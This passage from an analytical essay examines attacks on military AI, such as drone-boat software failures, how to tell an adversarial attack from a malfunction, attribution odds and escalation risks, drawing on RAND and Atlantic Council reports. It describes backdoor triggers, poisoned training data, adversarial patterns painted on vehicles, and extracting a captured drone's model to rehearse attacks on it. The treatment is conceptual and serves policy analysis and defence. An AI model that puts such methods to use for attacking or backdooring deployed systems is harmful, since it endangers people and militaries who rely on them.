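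Human observers can also make the same mistake together, as they did in 1944 when they relied on the same photographs. But 1,000 pilots differ in eyesight, training and attention, and some might question a picture that convinced the rest. Replacing them with copies of one detector removes this variety.

### Attack or malfunction

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats in an exercise off California. The boats rejected their inputs and idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 27 November 2025 excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. The drifting boats were a possible hazard to other vessels, and personnel worked through the night, until nine the next morning, to tow them to shore. TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* says more than a dozen failed.

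The boats relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the American defence company Anduril. In a follow-up report seen by the Journal, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. None of these accounts mentions an attacker, and the sailors' warning suggests an ordinary software fault.

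If the same thing had happened near a hostile coast, the officers on the scene would also have had to consider whether an enemy had sent the boats false commands, interfered with the signals they depended on, or tampered with the software before delivery. Each of these might have looked the same to the officers, with the boats stopping together and not responding.

Such breakdowns aren't rare in testing. Reuters reported that in July 2025, again off California, one drone boat stalled and another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. The boats were made by two other companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. When Reuters reported on failed tests of Anduril's Altius drone, a company spokesperson responded that test failures are a "natural – and intentional – part" of improving its systems. This is a reasonable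 account of how engineers develop weapons, but it also means that an army will already have a record of harmless failures when an enemy first causes one, and may mistake that one for another glitch.

A small attack can hide among ordinary failures. Suppose an enemy makes ten of the 1,000 drones fail in an operation in which 50 would have failed anyway. The army counts 60 failures, which is weak evidence of an attack because about 9% of operations without one would have at least that many. But the attack has succeeded if those ten drones were the only ones watching an important convoy.

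Mass failure is easier to notice but not much easier to explain. If the drones fail independently, the chance that 100 or more of them fail in one operation is below one in a billion. If that many do fail, the army can be almost certain that the failures have a common cause. That cause may be a pattern the enemy painted on its trucks, but it may also be a faulty update or an unusual kind of snow. Suppose an army's experience suggests that accidents stop a whole fleet in one operation out of 100, and its intelligence staff think enemy attacks would do so equally often. If the whole fleet stops, the probability that an attack caused it is then 50%.

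Failures in learned models are harder to investigate than failures in conventional software, which often crashes or records which step went wrong. A learned model seldom produces an error message. When deceived, it completes its calculation normally and may report high confidence, as the Go program KataGo did until just before it lost.

Investigators can replay the recorded images on a copy of the model. If the copy makes the same mistake, the cause lies in the images or the model, not a broken motor. That doesn't prove intent, because TrojAI found shortcuts that models had learned without any attacker. To test a suspicious pattern, investigators could replace it with random patterns of the same size and colours. If those do almost as much damage, chance is a plausible explanation. If the original works far better than all of them, it was probably optimised. Investigators can also check the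 model's weights against a signed checksum to see whether someone altered them after delivery. But if a drone explodes on its target, only the recordings it has already transmitted survive.

In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Kunertova (2026) argues that as AI systems become more complex, foreign interference becomes harder to distinguish from what engineers call normal accidents. These are serious failures that can arise in a system with many interacting parts, from combinations that nobody foresaw. Experts at a workshop for her study added that adversaries could exploit the difficulty of telling the two apart to deny responsibility.

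### Credibility, attribution and escalation

A government that can't tell whether its weapons broke down or were attacked may still have to respond within hours. RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence: Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* examines what could follow. The report, published on 29 September 2026 for the British Foreign Office, argues that researchers have mostly studied the strategic effects of AI that works and have paid little attention to what happens when an opponent disrupts it.

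The 2026 study used five scenarios to illustrate the range of consequences of attacks on military AI, so its findings are judgements about hypothetical crises. In RAND's 2022 report, Zhang and colleagues asked whether an opponent could carry out certain attacks, and mostly doubted it. The 2026 study instead covers what would follow from a successful attack, or from the belief that one was possible.

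That belief matters because, as RAND found, a country can lose credibility merely by seeming vulnerable. An ally might doubt that British drones would arrive and work as promised, and an adversary might take a risk it would otherwise avoid. Britain could not easily convince either of them otherwise, because proving that its drones resist attack would mean revealing how it tests and protects them.

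RAND also finds that adversarial AI may tip the balance in favour of the attacker. This follows if one pattern can stop many drones, but the failed patches in the desert are evidence against it. The finding is more persuasive for attacks on data and suppliers than for printed patterns on fast-moving vehicles.

Attribution involves two separate judgements. Investigators have to establish that an attack took place, and then who carried it out. RAND expects the second judgement to become harder as knowledge and tools spread to groups that aren't states. Suppose investigators are 60% sure that a failure was an attack and, if it was, 70% sure that a particular country was behind it. The probability that this country attacked is then

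0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42,

so it is more likely than not that the country did nothing. A leader who hears only the 70% might retaliate anyway.

The most serious risk involves nuclear weapons, because armed forces often use the same satellites, radars and communication networks for conventional and nuclear operations. An opponent who interferes with AI in such a network to stop conventional drones may also disrupt nuclear command without meaning to. The government under attack might then suspect an attempt to disable its nuclear forces before a larger strike. RAND warns that such entanglement could lead to escalation.

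An attacker can create a similar danger with false information, without breaking into the nuclear network. Saltini describes a case in which an attacker compromises surveillance systems that inform nuclear decision-makers, who then perceive an imminent threat that doesn't exist. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, points out that military AI may also leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, even if armies keep it out of nuclear weapon systems. An opaque recommendation from a decision-support system can bias leaders towards acting.

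Experts at Kunertova's workshop were less worried about deliberate escalation. They ranked possible responses to a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-guided drones. They tended to choose diplomacy and electronic warfare first, and considered a nuclear explosion meant to disable the drones' electronics the least likely and most escalatory response. They thought the response would depend on the target, the physical damage and the casualties, and hardly at all on whether the attacker used AI.

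This conclusion is compatible with RAND's because the workshop's participants knew that an attack had taken place. They also thought that the speed and opacity of AI could increase the risk of escalation by mistake. But their emphasis on casualties raises another problem. If an enemy launches nothing but deceives an American detector, and an American missile kills civilians as a result, most of the visible evidence points to the United States.

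RAND recommends that governments agree on red lines and response options, and set up channels for talking to rivals during an incident. It also advises them to share information about attacks with allies, review every serious incident and prepare fallback systems. Kunertova likewise wants NATO to practise passing on information through secondary systems. Such preparations help whatever caused the failure, because a unit that can keep working without its detector has time to investigate before anyone retaliates.

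The two reports' recommendations on openness conflict. Kunertova recommends that NATO deter opponents partly through ambiguity, by appearing resilient while keeping its sensitive AI systems opaque to outsiders. Sharing details of incidents with allies spreads the information this policy is meant to protect. A government could share the pattern that caused a failure without sharing the model, but an ally without a similar model could do little with the pattern.

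### Which differences are new

Kunertova's report also argues that the vulnerabilities of military AI resemble existing cyber risks and are not new in kind, but that their consequences have changed. If NATO comes to depend on AI to see, decide and act, interference with its data, models or computers could deprive it of those abilities at a critical moment.

The argument draws on published documents, interviews and the workshop. The experts expected opponents to blind reconnaissance sensors, spread misinformation that confuses the algorithms, cut undersea cables and spy on suppliers' laboratories. They considered people the most vulnerable part of an AI system, ahead of data and algorithms, because people fall for phishing emails and lose skills that they leave to machines. Cutting a cable or sending a phishing email requires no knowledge of gradients. If these attacks are the most likely,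 most of a defender's work is familiar.

Comiter takes the opposite view and calls attacks on AI "fundamentally different" from traditional cyberattacks. He points out that even a model carefully trained on clean data remains open to them. Attackers can use ordinary objects, such as pieces of tape on a stop sign. Saltini also holds that AI makes military systems vulnerable in ways that traditional platforms are not, but concedes that attacks meant only to make a system unavailable are not unique to AI.

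Part of this dispute is about what counts as a different kind of attack. If the categories are theft, tampering and false information, every attack in the eight cases fits one of them. Kunertova describes hidden triggers in training data and opponents who alter a drone's surroundings, so she and Comiter agree on the mechanisms. They disagree more about the remedy. In the future she considers most plausible, NATO can manage the risks with "disciplined cyber hygiene" and a resilient power supply. Comiter acknowledges that good security protects weights and training data, but it doesn't stop an opponent from painting a truck to fool a classifier. In RAND's small experiment, a classifier was only 18% accurate under attack even when everything about it was hidden from the attacker.

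Several features of attacks on AI weapons that seem new also appear in older methods. Ordinary decoys work without a break-in, and a software bug can disable many machines at once. Long before AI, compromised suppliers could sabotage conventional weapons, and forged documents misled intelligence officers. Ordinary deception is also hard to fix permanently, because an analyst who has learned to recognise one decoy can still fall for another.

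These weaknesses do differ from software bugs in how they can be repaired. Engineers can retrain a model to block one attack, but they can't locate the weakness or show that similar attacks no longer work. A buyer who distrusts a conventional program can have someone read its code, if the supplier provides it, but a full copy of a detector's weights reveals much less about what the detector will do.

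The main difference from ordinary deception is that an opponent can copy the observer. An opponent who captures a drone and extracts its model can secretly try a million patterns on it using a computer, then keep the one that works best. The Allies had no way to test that many designs for inflatable decoys on a German photo analyst in 1944. As the desert test showed, the pattern may still fail outdoors, so the opponent would also have to test it on a real camera.

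Learned models also make mistakes that people wouldn't. An officer can inspect camouflage by eye because the enemy's observers have similar eyes. But the officer can't tell by eye whether a striped print will hide a truck from a detector or whether a yellow square will activate a backdoor. The same difference helps the defender when a person sees the image, because the person may not be fooled by what fools the model.

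Each weakness on this list has some precedent. Attackers have long rehearsed on copies of ordinary software, and people have long been hard to protect against deception. But planners haven't dealt before with an observer that attackers can copy and rehearse on and that is also hard to protect against deception. They usually respond to a bug with a patch, but patching an AI model may leave it open to similar attacks. Taking a second look, the usual response to a decoy, adds little if the second drone runs the same model.
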